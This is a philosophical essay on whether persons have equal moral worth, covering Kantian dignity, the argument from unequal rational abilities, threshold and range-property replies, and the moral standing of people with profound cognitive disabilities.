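If persons have preeminent worth, we can explain why we should save five people rather than one, since five are worth more. This explanation isn't available if persons have incomparable worth, however large the numbers. Kerstein objects that, on the incomparable-worth view, someone who saved 50,000 people rather than five because many are worth more than a few would be violating human dignity.

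Tenenbaum thinks that the reason to save one person is never defeated by the supposedly greater value of saving two. In his example, Sam is wading towards a drowning baby, Chris, when a lifeguard phones to say that two babies are drowning in another pond. Tenenbaum thinks that Sam may carry on and save Chris. If the lifeguard had been offering to replace her shoes with an identical pair and some extra money, it would have been irrational to refuse, because she could only gain, but two babies aren't a better version of Chris. Tenenbaum still thinks that a rescuer who hasn't yet set out ought to save the larger group, though for a reason other than its greater value. His judgment about Sam becomes harder to share as the numbers rise, and it would be difficult to defend her staying with Chris if there were fifty babies in the other pond.

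Bader's account doesn't imply that five people are worth more than one, but it seems to leave room for saving the five. Suppose six people don't know which of them will be alone and which five will be together. If rescuers always save the larger group, each person has a five in six chance of surviving, compared with one in two if rescuers flip a coin. So all six could accept a policy of saving the larger group without anyone adding up what they are worth. The argument is weaker for a person who knows that she usually travels alone. It also justifies too much, since the same odds would favour dropping whoever is on the bridge into the train's path to save five others. A Kantian who uses it needs a separate prohibition on using people merely as means, which Kerstein, for example, puts ahead of everything else in his account.

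On Sensen's reading, the rescuer has to ask first what the moral law requires of someone who can't help everybody. He can't begin from the worth of the people in danger, because their worth follows from what the law requires.

Whichever reading is right, the person left behind need not have counted for less. The rescuer would have saved her if she had been one of the five, and would have left any of the five who had been in her place. The noble in the boat, by contrast, gets the last seat because of who he is.

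### Who belongs

Bader's account protects best against ranking people, but it protects only those who are already members. He argues that people with a bad will are members, because they are bound by the moral law and the law governs how members treat one another. If vicious people weren't members, they and good people would owe each other nothing, so a robber would do no wrong by robbing.

Membership requires the capacity to act morally, and Bader thinks the power to choose goals isn't enough. He cites Kant's remark that understanding and the ability to set ends give a human being only an outer value, for his usefulness. On this view, a being that could plan but couldn't grasp moral reasons would be a mere thing, and members could use it as they liked.

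So if dignity is all-or-nothing, it protects everyone who has it equally but gives no protection to anyone who lacks it. If it came in degrees, a person who fell slightly short would count only slightly less. A slaveholder doesn't have to claim that his slaves have less dignity than he has. He can agree with Bader about everything except whether they have the capacity for morality, and then treat them as property. His claim that they lack this capacity is false, but the argument from price and dignity doesn't show that.

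## The argument from unequal abilities

A slaveholder who denies that his slaves are capable of morality is wrong about the facts. But someone who accepts that slaves and their owners can all reason could still question whether they are equals, because some people reason better than others. If reason makes people ends, better reasoners might seem to be ends to a higher degree.

The philosopher Peter Singer raised a problem for people who rank humans above animals because humans have better minds. If a better mind justifies ranking a woman above a chimpanzee, it also seems to justify ranking her above a less intelligent woman. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls this the Singer Problem. It threatens basic equality, the claim that all human beings, or nearly all, have some fundamental moral property equally. The argument has four steps.

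1. A person's moral status rests on some property that she has.
2. Every plausible candidate for that property, such as reason, a sense of justice or the ability to direct one's own life, is a scalar property, meaning that people can have more or less of it.
3. If having the property gives someone status, having more of it gives her more status, unless something explains why not.
4. So people have unequal moral status.

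The third step is only a presumption, but Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, thinks it puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in equality.

The simplest reply is that people are equal because they are all equally human. Arneson responds by imagining an alien that looks like green slime but reasons as we do. It would be wrong to treat it badly just because it belonged to another species. So a being needn't be human to have our status, though being human might still be enough. The harder question is why belonging to a species should matter so much. Robert Nozick suggested that the difference between humans and animals might lie in a pattern too complicated to state briefly. Arneson answers that a Nazi could say the same about the difference between Aryans and Jews.

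Some people have accepted the conclusion, including the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall. Early in the twentieth century, he held that individuals or races with a capacity for a higher sort of well-being have a right to more than equal consideration (quoted in Kirby 2017, *Two Concepts of Basic Equality*).

Suppose we could measure the relevant capacity on a scale from 0 to 1, and that Ruth scores 0.9, Omar 0.6, Lena 0.3 and Tom 0.1. The simplest way to apply step 3 is to multiply each person's interests by her score, much as the paramedic halved Anna's. If Ruth and Lena each face a harm of 10, Ruth's harm counts as 9 and Lena's as 3, so Ruth gets help first. Nobody has such a scale, but the argument requires only that people differ in the capacity.

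### A threshold, and two objections to it

The American political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known reply in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He based equality on the capacities for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice, and required only a minimum of each. Meeting the minimum is a range property, which everything inside the range has equally. A village just inside the French border is as much in France as Paris is. If the minimum is 0.25, Ruth, Omar and Lena are all above it, so they have the property equally. Tom is below it, and what we owe him is a separate question.

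Two objections to this reply are easy to confuse. The variation objection concerns the people above the line. The gap between Ruth and Lena is 0.6, while the gap between Lena and Tom is only 0.2. It seems odd that the smaller gap should make an enormous difference to someone's status and the larger gap none. Arneson compares this to a theory on which height gives people status and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. Such a theory would have to explain why someone seven feet tall isn't a higher class of citizen.

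The arbitrariness objection is about where the minimum falls. A minimum of 0.35 would exclude Lena, and one of 0.05 would include Tom. Rawls doesn't say where the minimum lies, and one could ask of any exact figure why it isn't slightly higher or lower.

Answering one objection doesn't necessarily answer the other. Suppose scientists found that something new happens in the mind at exactly 0.25, as water freezes at exactly 0°C. The line would no longer be arbitrary, but we still wouldn't know why Ruth's extra 0.6 counts for nothing. We could also have an excellent reason to ignore differences among people above the line and still be unsure where to draw it.

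Rawls and several later writers answer the arbitrariness objection by saying that the line is vague. Nobody can say exactly when a man becomes tall, but some men clearly are. Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, reject this answer for two reasons. First, a grey area has edges too. If it's unclear whether beings between 0.2 and 0.3 have full status, someone has to explain why the doubt starts at 0.2 and not at 0.19. This isn't convincing on its own, since the edges of a grey area can also be vague, as they are with "tall". Their second and better reason is that vagueness is harmless when a parent tells a child to come in when it gets dark, but not when so much depends on which side of the line a being falls.

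The philosopher Jeff McMahan has proposed an intermediate status for beings in the grey area. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because an intermediate status needs two lines, one at the bottom and one at the top, and both would need defending.

The variation objection matters more for disputes about unequal regard, because they mostly concern people who are clearly above any sensible line. Arneson imagines someone claiming that the gap between the most perceptive saints and the most brutish film villains matters as much as the gap between persons and beings that just miss being persons. He asks what this person's mistake is, and we can't answer him by appealing to Rawls's range property. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, looks for an answer in a separate moral attitude that we owe to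 everyone with moral status, which would explain why differences above the line don't matter.

### Having the capacity at all

Kirby points out that many philosophers who say they are defending a range property actually rely on what he calls a bare property. Length comes in degrees, but having *some* length is all or nothing. Similarly, people might be equal because each has the relevant capacity to some degree. Ruth, Omar, Lena and Tom would then all qualify, since none scores zero. The difference between none and some also looks less arbitrary than the difference between 0.24 and 0.25.

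George Sher, for example, bases equality on the fact that each of us is a conscious subject with a point of view. Tom Parr and Adam Slavny base it on the capacity to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life. They say that people have an interest in using this capacity whether or not they use it well. A woman who manages her money badly may mind her brother taking over her bank account just as much as an accountant would.

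Kirby answers that this only moves the problem. If having some idea of a good life gives someone an interest in running her own life, we can still ask why a clearer and better-considered idea doesn't give her a greater interest. Arneson makes the point with a creature that sets itself only three goals in its life, deciding once every ten years to have lunch. If the bare capacity to set goals were enough, this creature would be our equal. Arneson concludes that we care instead about the ability to choose sensibly among complicated alternatives, and that this ability comes in degrees.

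Arneson also considers Kant's own answer. Kant wrote that as a young man he had despised "the know-nothing rabble" until Rousseau changed his mind. He came to think that people owe their worth to moral freedom, which a labourer has as fully as a scholar, and that ordinary intelligence is enough to tell right from wrong. Arneson doubts this, because some moral problems are very hard. A Kantian could reply that everyone can at least do what she *thinks* is right. But Arneson isn't sure that this is always valuable, since a man whose conscience is always mistaken might do less harm if he were too weak to follow it. People also differ in how well they resist temptation. A Kantian could finally say that everyone is equally able to *try*, but Arneson expects this ability to vary like any other.

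Floris and Timmer add that the line between having no autonomy and having some is arbitrary as well. Autonomy depends on simpler abilities such as memory and understanding, and nobody has a principled account of how much of these a being needs to have any autonomy. They admit that it isn't arbitrary to respect the choices only of beings that can choose, but it is hard to say at what point a being becomes able to choose.

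A different reply attacks step 3 directly. According to *The problem of equal moral status*, the puzzle arises only if we assume that if a valuable property calls for some response, every variation in it calls for a different response. The assumption is often false. Anyone who can read a "No entry" sign is responsible for obeying it. A professor of literature reads far better than a builder, but she has no greater duty to stay out, because reading skill beyond what is needed to understand the sign doesn't matter. Perhaps the capacity for morality is like this. Anyone who can understand that she mustn't cheat others can be blamed for cheating them, and can fairly complain if they cheat her.

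This example answers the variation objection better than it answers the arbitrariness objection, because some people can only half read the sign. It doesn't prove that moral status works the same way. But it does show that having more of a property doesn't always bring more of the status that depends on it, so someone who believes in unequal status also needs to explain why greater abilities would bring greater moral status.

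### Refusing to look

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Ian Carter (2011) offers a moral reason for ignoring the differences above the line. He argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. Once we know that Lena has the minimum, we shouldn't ask how far above it she is. An official registering voters may check that Lena and Ruth both qualify, but he must not go on to ask which of them is more capable.

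Carter's reason for this, as Kirby reconstructs it, is that people hold one another responsible, which involves praise, blame and resentment, and we would start explaining their actions away if we looked at the abilities behind them. Suppose a woman tells her husband that she is angry with him, and he replies that she has always had poor impulse control. He may be right about her impulses, but he has stopped treating her as someone whose anger he has to answer.

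One objection is that teachers and employers have to assess people's abilities every day. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter 2019) responds by separating basic from non-basic capacities. On one version of his view, individuals must not look into one another's basic capacities as agents, and the state must also ignore certain other capacities. A teacher can then mark a pupil's essay without judging how much of a person the pupil is.

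Kirby has two objections. The first is that the duty not to look might itself be stronger towards some people than others. If we avoid looking because agency is valuable, we might have more reason to protect someone who has more of it. The second is that looking doesn't always explain away a person's agency. English law has traditionally reduced murder to manslaughter if the killer lost control after being provoked. To decide this, a court has to look into the killer's state of mind, yet it still holds him responsible for what he did. Christopher Bennett defends Carter by saying that courts look only to find out what the accused really did, and that this respects his agency. Kirby agrees that it respects his agency but points out that the court is still looking.

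Christiano raises the deeper problem in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*. On Carter's view, we may inspect people's capacities to see whether they reach the minimum, but we may not look any further. If there could be a second, higher threshold, we would have as much reason to look for that one. And if Ruth really did have a higher status than Lena, refusing to look would only hide this. Carter gives a good reason for treating people as though they were equals, which may be all a voting official needs, but it doesn't settle whether they are equals.

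### Rights that don't need comparing

Christiano looks for a difference in kind between persons and other animals. Dogs and apes feel pain, anticipate the future and follow something like social norms. But as far as we can tell, only persons can ask whether their norms are good and change them. Christiano infers, as Kant and some earlier philosophers did, that such a being doesn't exist for anyone else's use.

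Lena can understand values and run her own life, so nobody may use her merely as a means. We can see this without knowing Ruth's score, because the right doesn't depend on any comparison. Kirby objects that if reason gives people a right not to be used, more reason might give them a stronger right. Kirby adds that most societies in history have had hierarchies of who may use whom.

The answer depends on how strict the right is. If nobody may ever use another person merely as a means, we can respect everyone's right at the same time by using nobody that way, and the question of whose right is stronger never comes up. Kant's strictness, which looks like a weakness in the trolley cases, is an advantage here. But Christiano thinks that extreme circumstances can override the right, and he admits that if someone has to go overboard from a lifeboat, his view might give us a reason to push out the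 least rational passenger.

Even a strict right against being used doesn't settle whom a hospital should treat first. For questions like this, Christiano sees two options. We could let differences in rational capacity modestly affect status, so that more rational people may have better opportunities for well-being. Or we could treat those differences like differences in talent, which are a matter of luck and don't entitle anyone to a better life.

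Christiano leans towards the second option because of an example. Two people with the same education love a Beethoven string quartet, but one hears far more in it because she has a greater capacity to appreciate it. If a drug could help the other listener hear as much, it would seem unfair not to give it to him. That unfairness would make no sense if the difference in capacity were a difference in status, because his claims on us would depend on his existing status, and it's hard to see how that could give him a claim to a higher one.

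Christiano acknowledges two difficulties. First, his view seems to imply that we should move some of the better listener's capacity to the other if we could, a conclusion he resists. Second, he has to explain why we don't owe a chimpanzee a drug that would make it rational. He answers that the drug would replace the chimpanzee with a different kind of being, whereas it would only improve the listener, but he admits that this relies on a difficult theory of essences. Still, the comparison with talent has a large advantage over the other replies, because it implies that Lena's lower score doesn't weaken her claims at all and may even give her a claim to extra help.

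### The wrong of treating people as inferior

As Galeotti (2018) explains, in *Humanity without Dignity* (2017) Andrea Sangiovanni provisionally assumes that people are equal and asks what is wrong with violations of that equality, instead of looking for a common property that gives people their worth. He answers that treating people as inferior is wrong when it is cruel, and that it is cruel when it attacks their ability to keep an integral sense of self, which is roughly an intact sense of who they are and some control over how others see them. Slaveholders did this when they gave their slaves new names and sold their children, and Sangiovanni can explain why it was wrong without measuring anyone's ability to reason.

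The approach works best for open humiliation and worst for quiet discounting. The nurse who discounts some patients but still follows the queue doesn't attack anyone's sense of self, and patients who wait an extra hour without finding out why may not suffer such an attack either. Yet the nurse and the hospital staff both regard some people as less of an end. Sangiovanni explains why we mustn't treat people as inferiors better than he explains why nobody is inferior.

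### Full boxes

Kirby thinks both range properties and bare properties fail because they try to ignore differences of degree. He suggests using those differences instead. For example, boxes that range from one cubic metre to a hundred can't all hold the same amount, but each can be empty, half full or full, so they all have the same *relative* potential.

Kirby takes the application to people from a neglected 1944 passage by the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg. Spiegelberg thought that the moral value of an effort depends on the fraction of their ability that a person uses, not on what they achieve. Suppose that the most good Ruth can do is 0.9 and the most Lena can do is 0.3. If Ruth does 0.45 and Lena does 0.3, Ruth has done more good, but she has used half of her ability while Lena has used all of hers. Lena's effort therefore has twice the moral value. Both women can use any fraction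 of their ability, from 0 to 1, so they are equally able to achieve moral value, even though their other abilities are unequal.

Basing equality on relative potential, the capacity to use all of one's own ability, doesn't require a threshold above zero, and it is compatible with more ability bringing more power to do good. It also fits Kant's view that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing (4:394). But people have equal relative potential in any ability. Everyone can run as fast as she can, and this doesn't make everyone equal as a runner. So the argument depends on whether the fraction of her ability that a person can use matters more than the amount she has. Arneson's point about trying also applies here. If some people find it harder than others to use all their ability, then either they don't have an equal chance of doing so, or we have to count this difficulty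 as a limit on their ability, which makes the equality true by definition.

Kirby also has to say what follows from this equality. He imagines two people who live equally good lives. One has great gifts and saves her country, while the other has few and is kind to her neighbours. He suggests that it's unjust for equally good efforts to make such unequal differences to the world, and that society should try to even out people's chances to matter. This idea is appealing, but it doesn't obviously lead to equal rights. Kirby claims only that the remaining questions are whether relative potential matters and how much.

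### Equality among persons or superiority over animals

Most people who believe persons are equal also believe persons matter much more than animals. Kant did, since he thought persons have dignity and animals only a price. Floris and Timmer argue that nobody can consistently hold both beliefs.

The argument starts from the arbitrariness objection. Every view of moral status needs a line, and no line has a principled place, so the line shouldn't make much difference to beings close to it. Only beings far apart on the scale can differ greatly in status. Suppose a dolphin scores 0.2 and Lena, just across the line, scores 0.3. Lena may then count for somewhat more than the dolphin, but not a great deal more. If Lena and Ruth are equals, the same is true of Ruth. So Ruth can count for a great deal more than the dolphin only if she counts for more than Lena.

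In their own example, Floris and Timmer put a three-year-old child in Lena's place. Hardly anyone will accept that a young child's interests matter less than an adult's, so they keep equality and give up superiority. Persons would still have some priority, but not enough to justify harming dolphins or apes for entertainment or small medical improvements.

A Kantian might deny that the dolphin is anywhere near the line. If no known animal can ask whether it ought to do what it wants, they all score close to zero, and the line can fall anywhere between them and ordinary adults without changing any animal's status. This would answer Floris and Timmer if no one fell in that gap, but every child passes through it while growing up, and some adults never leave it. The Kantian therefore needs a separate reason to give these people full status, and that reason can't simply be their present abilities.

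Shelly Kagan accepts most of the argument from unequal abilities. In his view, any being with some autonomy has some rights, and "the higher the level of autonomy, the stronger the rights". Lloyd explains in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that Kagan thinks an equally severe harm is worse in a human being than in a dog or a cow. Kagan also bases status partly on the capacities that an individual might have or could have had, according to Ouyang (2024), who criticises the view in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*. So Tom might have a higher status than his actual score would give him if he could easily have scored 0.6.

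Taken strictly, Kagan's view implies that Ruth has stronger rights than Lena, but for practical reasons he settles for a few separate levels of status. Floris and Timmer point out that this brings thresholds back.

There are strong practical reasons to treat people as equals. Arneson notes that any attempt to sort people by rational autonomy would be very unreliable, because it has many sides, behaviour is a poor guide to it, and prejudice distorts our judgments of one another. But he doubts that this is all we mean by equality. He thinks his right to live as he chooses counts for as much as anyone's, although nobody disputes that he is less intelligent than many people. If someone invented a perfect test of rational autonomy, most of us wouldn't conclude that Ruth should go first.

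Arneson sees some advantage in Singer's own solution, which gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A toothache of a given strength then counts the same in Ruth, Lena or a rat, and nobody needs to rank persons. But if intellectual achievement makes a life much better, the interests of geniuses may still outweigh other people's. Equal weight also doesn't rule out using people, as in the case of the surgeon who kills one man to save five.

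### Equality without a foundation

Paul Sagar thinks that all attempts to base equality on a shared property fail, and that equality doesn't need such a basis. In *Basic Equality* (2024), he argues that we become committed to equality through the practice of treating others as equals. Gilabert (2024) summarises his defence in *Basic Equality. By Paul Sagar*. People tend to believe that each kind of thing has an essence. This has often led them to treat some groups as lesser humans, but it can also support the belief that all humans share an essence. Sagar considers this shared essence a fiction, but thinks we have good reason to live by it because societies that do so are less cruel and unjust. He thinks we can do this even when we know it is a fiction.

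Gilabert objects that, on Sagar's view, we would stop being equals if everyone stopped treating one another as equals, a consequence Sagar accepts. Most people who believe in equality think such a society would be making a terrible mistake. This objection is strong, because people who complain of unequal regard are usually saying that others have got something wrong about them. Rogers (2026) makes a related criticism of defences that rest on the evils of denying equality. Such a defence objects to hierarchy only because of the effects it happens to have, and so concedes that a harmless hierarchy might be acceptable. Rogers also thinks that existing accounts can't explain why a threshold matters, and tries to base equality on the badness of social alienation instead.

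In *The peculiar idea of respect for a capacity*, Dean also rejects step 1. He believes we have a duty to respect everyone, except perhaps the most despicable people, but denies that this duty has to come from respect for a capacity they share. For example, the duty might exist because universal respect has the best results. That would avoid the problem of degrees, but the duty would then depend on those results.

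Anne Phillips (2024) goes further in *When equality needs no justification* and refuses to justify equality at all. She observes that people have often proclaimed everyone naturally equal while excluding women, the poor and other races. She thinks this is no accident, because if equality depends on facts about human nature, anyone who wants to exclude a group has only to deny that those facts are true of its members. She thinks present-day accounts of equality still follow this pattern, and that talk of moral equality hides how much people's standing depends on reducing material inequality.

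Her warning doesn't show that the arguments from a shared property are unsound, since people can misuse a sound argument. Such arguments have also helped. For example, opponents of slavery cited the poems Phillis Wheatley wrote while she was a slave in Boston as evidence that Africans weren't naturally inferior. But in replying this way, they accepted that Africans had to prove their abilities, though nobody asked Europeans for similar evidence before granting them their freedom.

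## People with severe cognitive disabilities

Rawls's minimum excluded Tom, who scored 0.1, from the group of equals. Slaveholders excluded their slaves from it by saying something false about them. But some human beings really can't reason about what to do and never will, and Kant's theory seems to deny them standing even when people apply it correctly.

1. Only rational beings are ends in themselves.
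2. Someone is a rational being only if she has the capacity to choose goals for reasons or, on stricter readings, to grasp what morality requires.
3. Some human beings lack that capacity and will never have it.
4. So some human beings are not ends in themselves.

Being regarded as not a person is worse than being regarded as less of an end, because a human being who wasn't a person would have no claims for anyone to discount. Rawls, who drew a similar line, thought we obviously have duties to all human beings, however severe their disabilities. *The problem of the Kantian line* quotes him asking whether we would have to reject his theory of justice if it couldn't be extended to these cases.

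### Who the argument is about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term "radical cognitive disability" for impairments that prevent someone from developing capacities such as practical reasoning or a sense of herself as lasting through time. Most people with intellectual disabilities don't have such impairments. Few philosophers would deny full moral standing to a man with a moderate impairment who chooses his own friends and knows when he has broken a promise.

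The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay rejects premise 3, or at least doubts that we could ever know it to be true of anyone. Jeff McMahan replies that brains develop gradually, so it would be surprising if none had ever stopped partway. He is probably right, but a doctor can't tell from this whether a particular patient is such a person. Carers and relatives often report noticing more wishes and moods the longer they spend with someone who at first seemed unable to communicate.

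The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a very strong presumption that every human being has full moral status. Wrongly denying someone that status would be terrible, and treating people as members of the moral community can bring out abilities they wouldn't otherwise develop. This is a good rule for hospitals. But the presumption protects people only because we might be wrong about them, so a perfect test of mental capacity would remove the protection from anyone who failed it.

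Suppose we are right that Joseph, who is 34 and has had a profound cognitive impairment since birth, has never weighed one plan against another. He doesn't speak. He laughs when his sister Miriam sings and pulls away when strangers touch him. He needs a hip operation that would end years of pain but mean a frightening month in hospital. While he is under anaesthetic, the surgeon could also take some bone marrow, which would save a stranger's life and leave Joseph sore for a few days.

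If the inference is sound, the surgeon can't wrong Joseph. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it dulls our sympathy for other people (6:443), and he would have to say the same about hurting Joseph. Hardly anyone can believe this, so Kantians have looked for a mistake in the first two premises.

### A rational kind of being

In *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, Fix rejects premise 2 by distinguishing between having a capacity and having developed it. Neither a newborn nor a rock can talk. But if people talk to both for three years, only the child will learn to speak, so the child must have had an undeveloped capacity for speech from the start. Fix thinks every human being likewise has practical reason by nature, though people develop it to different degrees. This fits Kant's remark that the nature of persons already marks them out as ends (4:428).

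On this view, Joseph has practical reason but can't develop or use it. Others must help him become as independent as he can, which is a good reason to repair his hip. But Fix thinks morality is about giving one another a say over whether and how we interact. Joseph can't have a say, and taking his marrow does nothing for him, so the surgeon presumably shouldn't take it.

The comparison with the rock works because the child learns to talk. Joseph won't learn to reason whatever anyone does, so Fix has to rely on what is natural for human beings in general. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls this the nature-of-the-kind argument and objects that it could also lower people's standing. If all human beings were sinful by nature and deserved hell, except for one woman whom God created without sin, a just God wouldn't send her to hell for what is typical of her kind.

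The example isn't decisive, because punishment has to depend on the individual in a way that protection may not. The woman would suffer for other people's faults, whereas Joseph would only gain from other people's abilities. But an animal with the same abilities as Joseph would be left out, and Fix's general account of human nature doesn't explain why Joseph's own standing should depend on what other human beings can do. (Fix does hold that we can wrong animals, because they have wills of their own, though we owe them different things.)

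Appeals to potential are weaker still, because Joseph lacks the potential that infants have. They might help explain infants' moral status, although the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that a potential president has no right to command the army. Kagan would add that Joseph *could have had* normal abilities if his brain had developed differently. David DeGrazia asks why this kind of bad luck should raise anyone's moral status.

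### Fragments of reason

In his half of Wood and O'Neill's *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature*, Allen Wood accepts that people like Joseph aren't persons in Kant's technical sense, but denies that this leaves them without protection. He drops Kant's assumption that we can respect rational nature only by respecting persons, and says that we should also respect "fragments" of rational nature and the conditions that make it possible. Joseph's fear, affection and preferences would then matter in themselves.

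*The problem of the Kantian line* objects that oxygen is also a necessary condition of human reason, and nobody owes respect to oxygen. Wood can answer this by relying more on fragments of mind and less on conditions. The objection that dogs also have preferences and affections is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* observes that Wood's approach seems to put animals, infants and people with severe impairments on a par with everyone else. If he avoids this by saying that a fragment calls for less respect than the whole, Joseph has some standing but is less of an end than Miriam.

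### A longer list of capacities

In *Inclusive Dignity*, Gilabert rejects premise 1. He agrees with Kant that dignity belongs to individuals and limits what others may do to them, but not that it rests on moral reasoning alone. He also bases it on sentience, empathy, creativity and simpler kinds of practical reasoning, and thinks having some of these capacities is enough. On this view, Joseph has dignity because he can feel pain and enjoy company, and many animals have dignity too.

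Gilabert calls this standing "status-dignity" and distinguishes it from "condition-dignity", which people have when others actually treat them as their standing requires. A slave has status-dignity but lacks condition-dignity. If a home leaves Joseph in a wet bed all day, he keeps his status-dignity, which is why the neglect wrongs him. Rights protect people's interest in keeping, developing and using the capacities that give them dignity. Joseph therefore has a strong claim to the hip operation, which would let him move about and be with people. Whether he has a claim to keep his marrow depends on what it is reasonable to ask of him for a stranger's sake, and the theory alone doesn't settle that.

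Gilabert says that we should revise his list of capacities if it makes us insensitive to someone, which may look like choosing the list to get the result he wants. He replies that our judgments about particular cases are evidence for the list, while the capacities on it explain why those judgments are right. This seems a fair reply, since scientists also revise a theory to fit their observations and then use it to explain them.

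But Gilabert admits a more serious difficulty. If a wildfire traps a human being and a dog and rescuers can save only one, he thinks they should save the human being, because she has a greater range of valuable capacities. If the fire traps Joseph and Miriam, he finds it odious to compare them, even though Miriam also has a greater range of capacities than Joseph. He says he hasn't yet reconciled these two judgments. He has shown how Joseph can be an end, but he hasn't shown that Joseph is no less of an end than Miriam.

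### Kittay's objection

Kittay, whose daughter has profound cognitive disabilities, thinks it is a mistake to look for a qualifying capacity. She rejects the assumption behind premises 1 and 2, that an individual's moral standing must come from their own mental powers. She thinks being somebody's child is enough. Joseph is a mother's son, as everyone is, and we can know this without testing him. Kittay also says that being human means sharing a form of life, with its own hopes, fears and ways of knowing other people.

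Other philosophers, such as Cora Diamond and Stephen Mulhall, hold that learning what a human being is includes learning how to treat one. We give people names, for example, and we don't eat them even when they are dead. We don't work out these practices from a list of human abilities. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that we are more certain that all human beings are equals than we could be of any argument to the contrary. On this approach, the surgeon shouldn't need a theory to see that Joseph isn't a supply of marrow for other people.

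McMahan answers that Joseph shares our language and culture no more than a dog does. If simpler kinds of sharing are enough, some dogs share more of our life than Joseph can. McMahan quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who called the two dogs he and his partner adopted "our surrogate children". And if people like Joseph have standing because it is our custom to recognise them, they had less standing when society shut them away in dismal institutions. McMahan rightly finds this unacceptable, since the institutions were so bad because they failed people who already had claims.

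McMahan also argues that relationships give reasons only to the people in them. Miriam has special duties to Joseph because he is her brother, but an intelligent Martian would have no such reason to spare him. Kittay means her appeal to being somebody's child to bind everyone, but it is hard to see how a relationship between two people could do this unless we also learn something about the child from it. The child does matter for his own sake, and other people often notice this because of a parent's love. That is a reason to listen to Kittay about what people like her daughter can feel and enjoy, but something about them as individuals may still explain why they matter.

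### What Singer and McMahan conclude

Singer and McMahan think the inference exposes a prejudice in favour of our own species. They argue that if Joseph's abilities are no greater than a chimpanzee's, the word "human" can't justify treating the two very differently. Scientists have used large numbers of chimpanzees and other primates in painful and often lethal research, but Joseph may take part in risky research only if it is likely to benefit him, the risk of harm is negligible and his legal representative agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* mention a US rule that allows regulators to approve some drugs based on animal tests when testing them on people would be unethical. Tests on animals similar to us are more informative, so the similarity exposes those animals to harm instead of protecting them.

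McMahan wants to reduce the gap mostly by treating animals better. But he also accepts that if we may kill an animal to save several people, we may kill a human being with the same capacities, provided nobody has a special relationship with either. On this view, Miriam's love would count against killing Joseph, and he would have much less protection without her.

Singer's principle of equal consideration gives Joseph's pain the same weight as anyone else's, so it supports the hip operation. It probably supports taking the marrow too, because a few days of soreness matter less than a life. This doesn't rank Joseph below others, since the same reasoning would apply to anybody's marrow. But Singer thinks death is much worse for someone who has plans for the future, so if Joseph and Miriam needed the same ventilator, his interest in living would count for less than hers.

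The argument from consistency is a strong reason to stop treating chimpanzees as tools, but a much weaker reason to protect Joseph less, because we can be consistent by protecting both. It does rule out holding both that only moral reasoning gives anyone a claim and that Joseph has a full claim because he was born human.

### Deciding for Joseph

Somebody has to decide about Joseph's hip, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could ask what Joseph would reasonably object to if he could understand the question. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a trustee to an artificial leg, because she does part of another person's thinking, as the leg does part of his walking, without replacing his ideas with her own. The comparison suits a man who knows which flat he likes but can't work out the rent. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and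 Moral Status*, accept that such help gives many people more control over their lives, but deny that it can do so for people who lack self-consciousness. It's hard to see how any of the thinking is Joseph's if Miriam does all of it.

Her judgment should still carry great weight, because she knows what frightens him and how his face looks when he is in pain. But knowing what Joseph wants doesn't entitle her to give away his marrow. If he is an end, then on Kleingeld's account the surgeon who takes it uses him merely as a means, since he can't consent. The hip operation doesn't use him, because it is for his benefit. The answer might change if the marrow were for Miriam, since Joseph would suffer terribly if she died.

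People with milder impairments have their own opinions, which a guardian may overrule too readily. Crooked Timber's *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008) asks what guardians should do about the right "to eat too many donuts and take a nap", a phrase from the title of an article on developmental disabilities. If a man fully understands what biscuits do to him, a guardian who locks them away cares about his health but gives too little weight to his authority to decide for himself.

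Caring for someone doesn't always amount to treating him as an end. A breeder may look after her horses well because healthy horses sell for more, and a home might keep Joseph clean and fed only because inspectors visit. The staff treat him as an end if they look after him for his own sake and would continue if Miriam died and the inspections stopped. They should also let him decide the few things he can. If he pulls away while they are washing him, they should stop unless leaving him unwashed would make him ill. But even kind staff fail to treat him as an end if they would let a surgeon take his kidney without hesitation.

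### Whether to debate it

Many disability scholars object to the debate itself. Some find the comparisons with animals unnecessary and offensive. Philosophers often reply that they are discussing an imagined group, defined by the capacities it lacks. Kittay and others answer that readers will always take such descriptions to refer to actual people. Silvers, who was disabled, criticised the idea of moral status because it encourages people to exclude others. She preferred to ask how a scheme of social cooperation could include as many beings as possible.

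Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability who has Parkinson's disease, describes her friendly relations with Singer in *The Personal Value of Conversations Across Serious Disagreement* (2025). She thinks some of his views are harmful and that the people they target are fully justified in their anger. One commenter suggested that nobody who could understand Singer's views would be a target of them, because the views concern infants who will never be conscious. Barnes replied that Singer's original example in *Practical Ethics* was an infant with haemophilia, a condition much closer to those that many disabled adults live with. Another commenter pointed out that people are often bad at judging which disabled lives are worth living.

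Barnes gives her own reasons for talking to Singer and doesn't say that others must talk to him. She understood his position better after hearing it from him than from his critics. He also raised objections that other people were too embarrassed to put to a disabled speaker, and she needed those objections to improve her work. A commenter answered that this helps only when the other side argues in good faith. Nobody has to discuss with an opponent whether they themselves should have been allowed to live, and Barnes's reasons are compatible with this.

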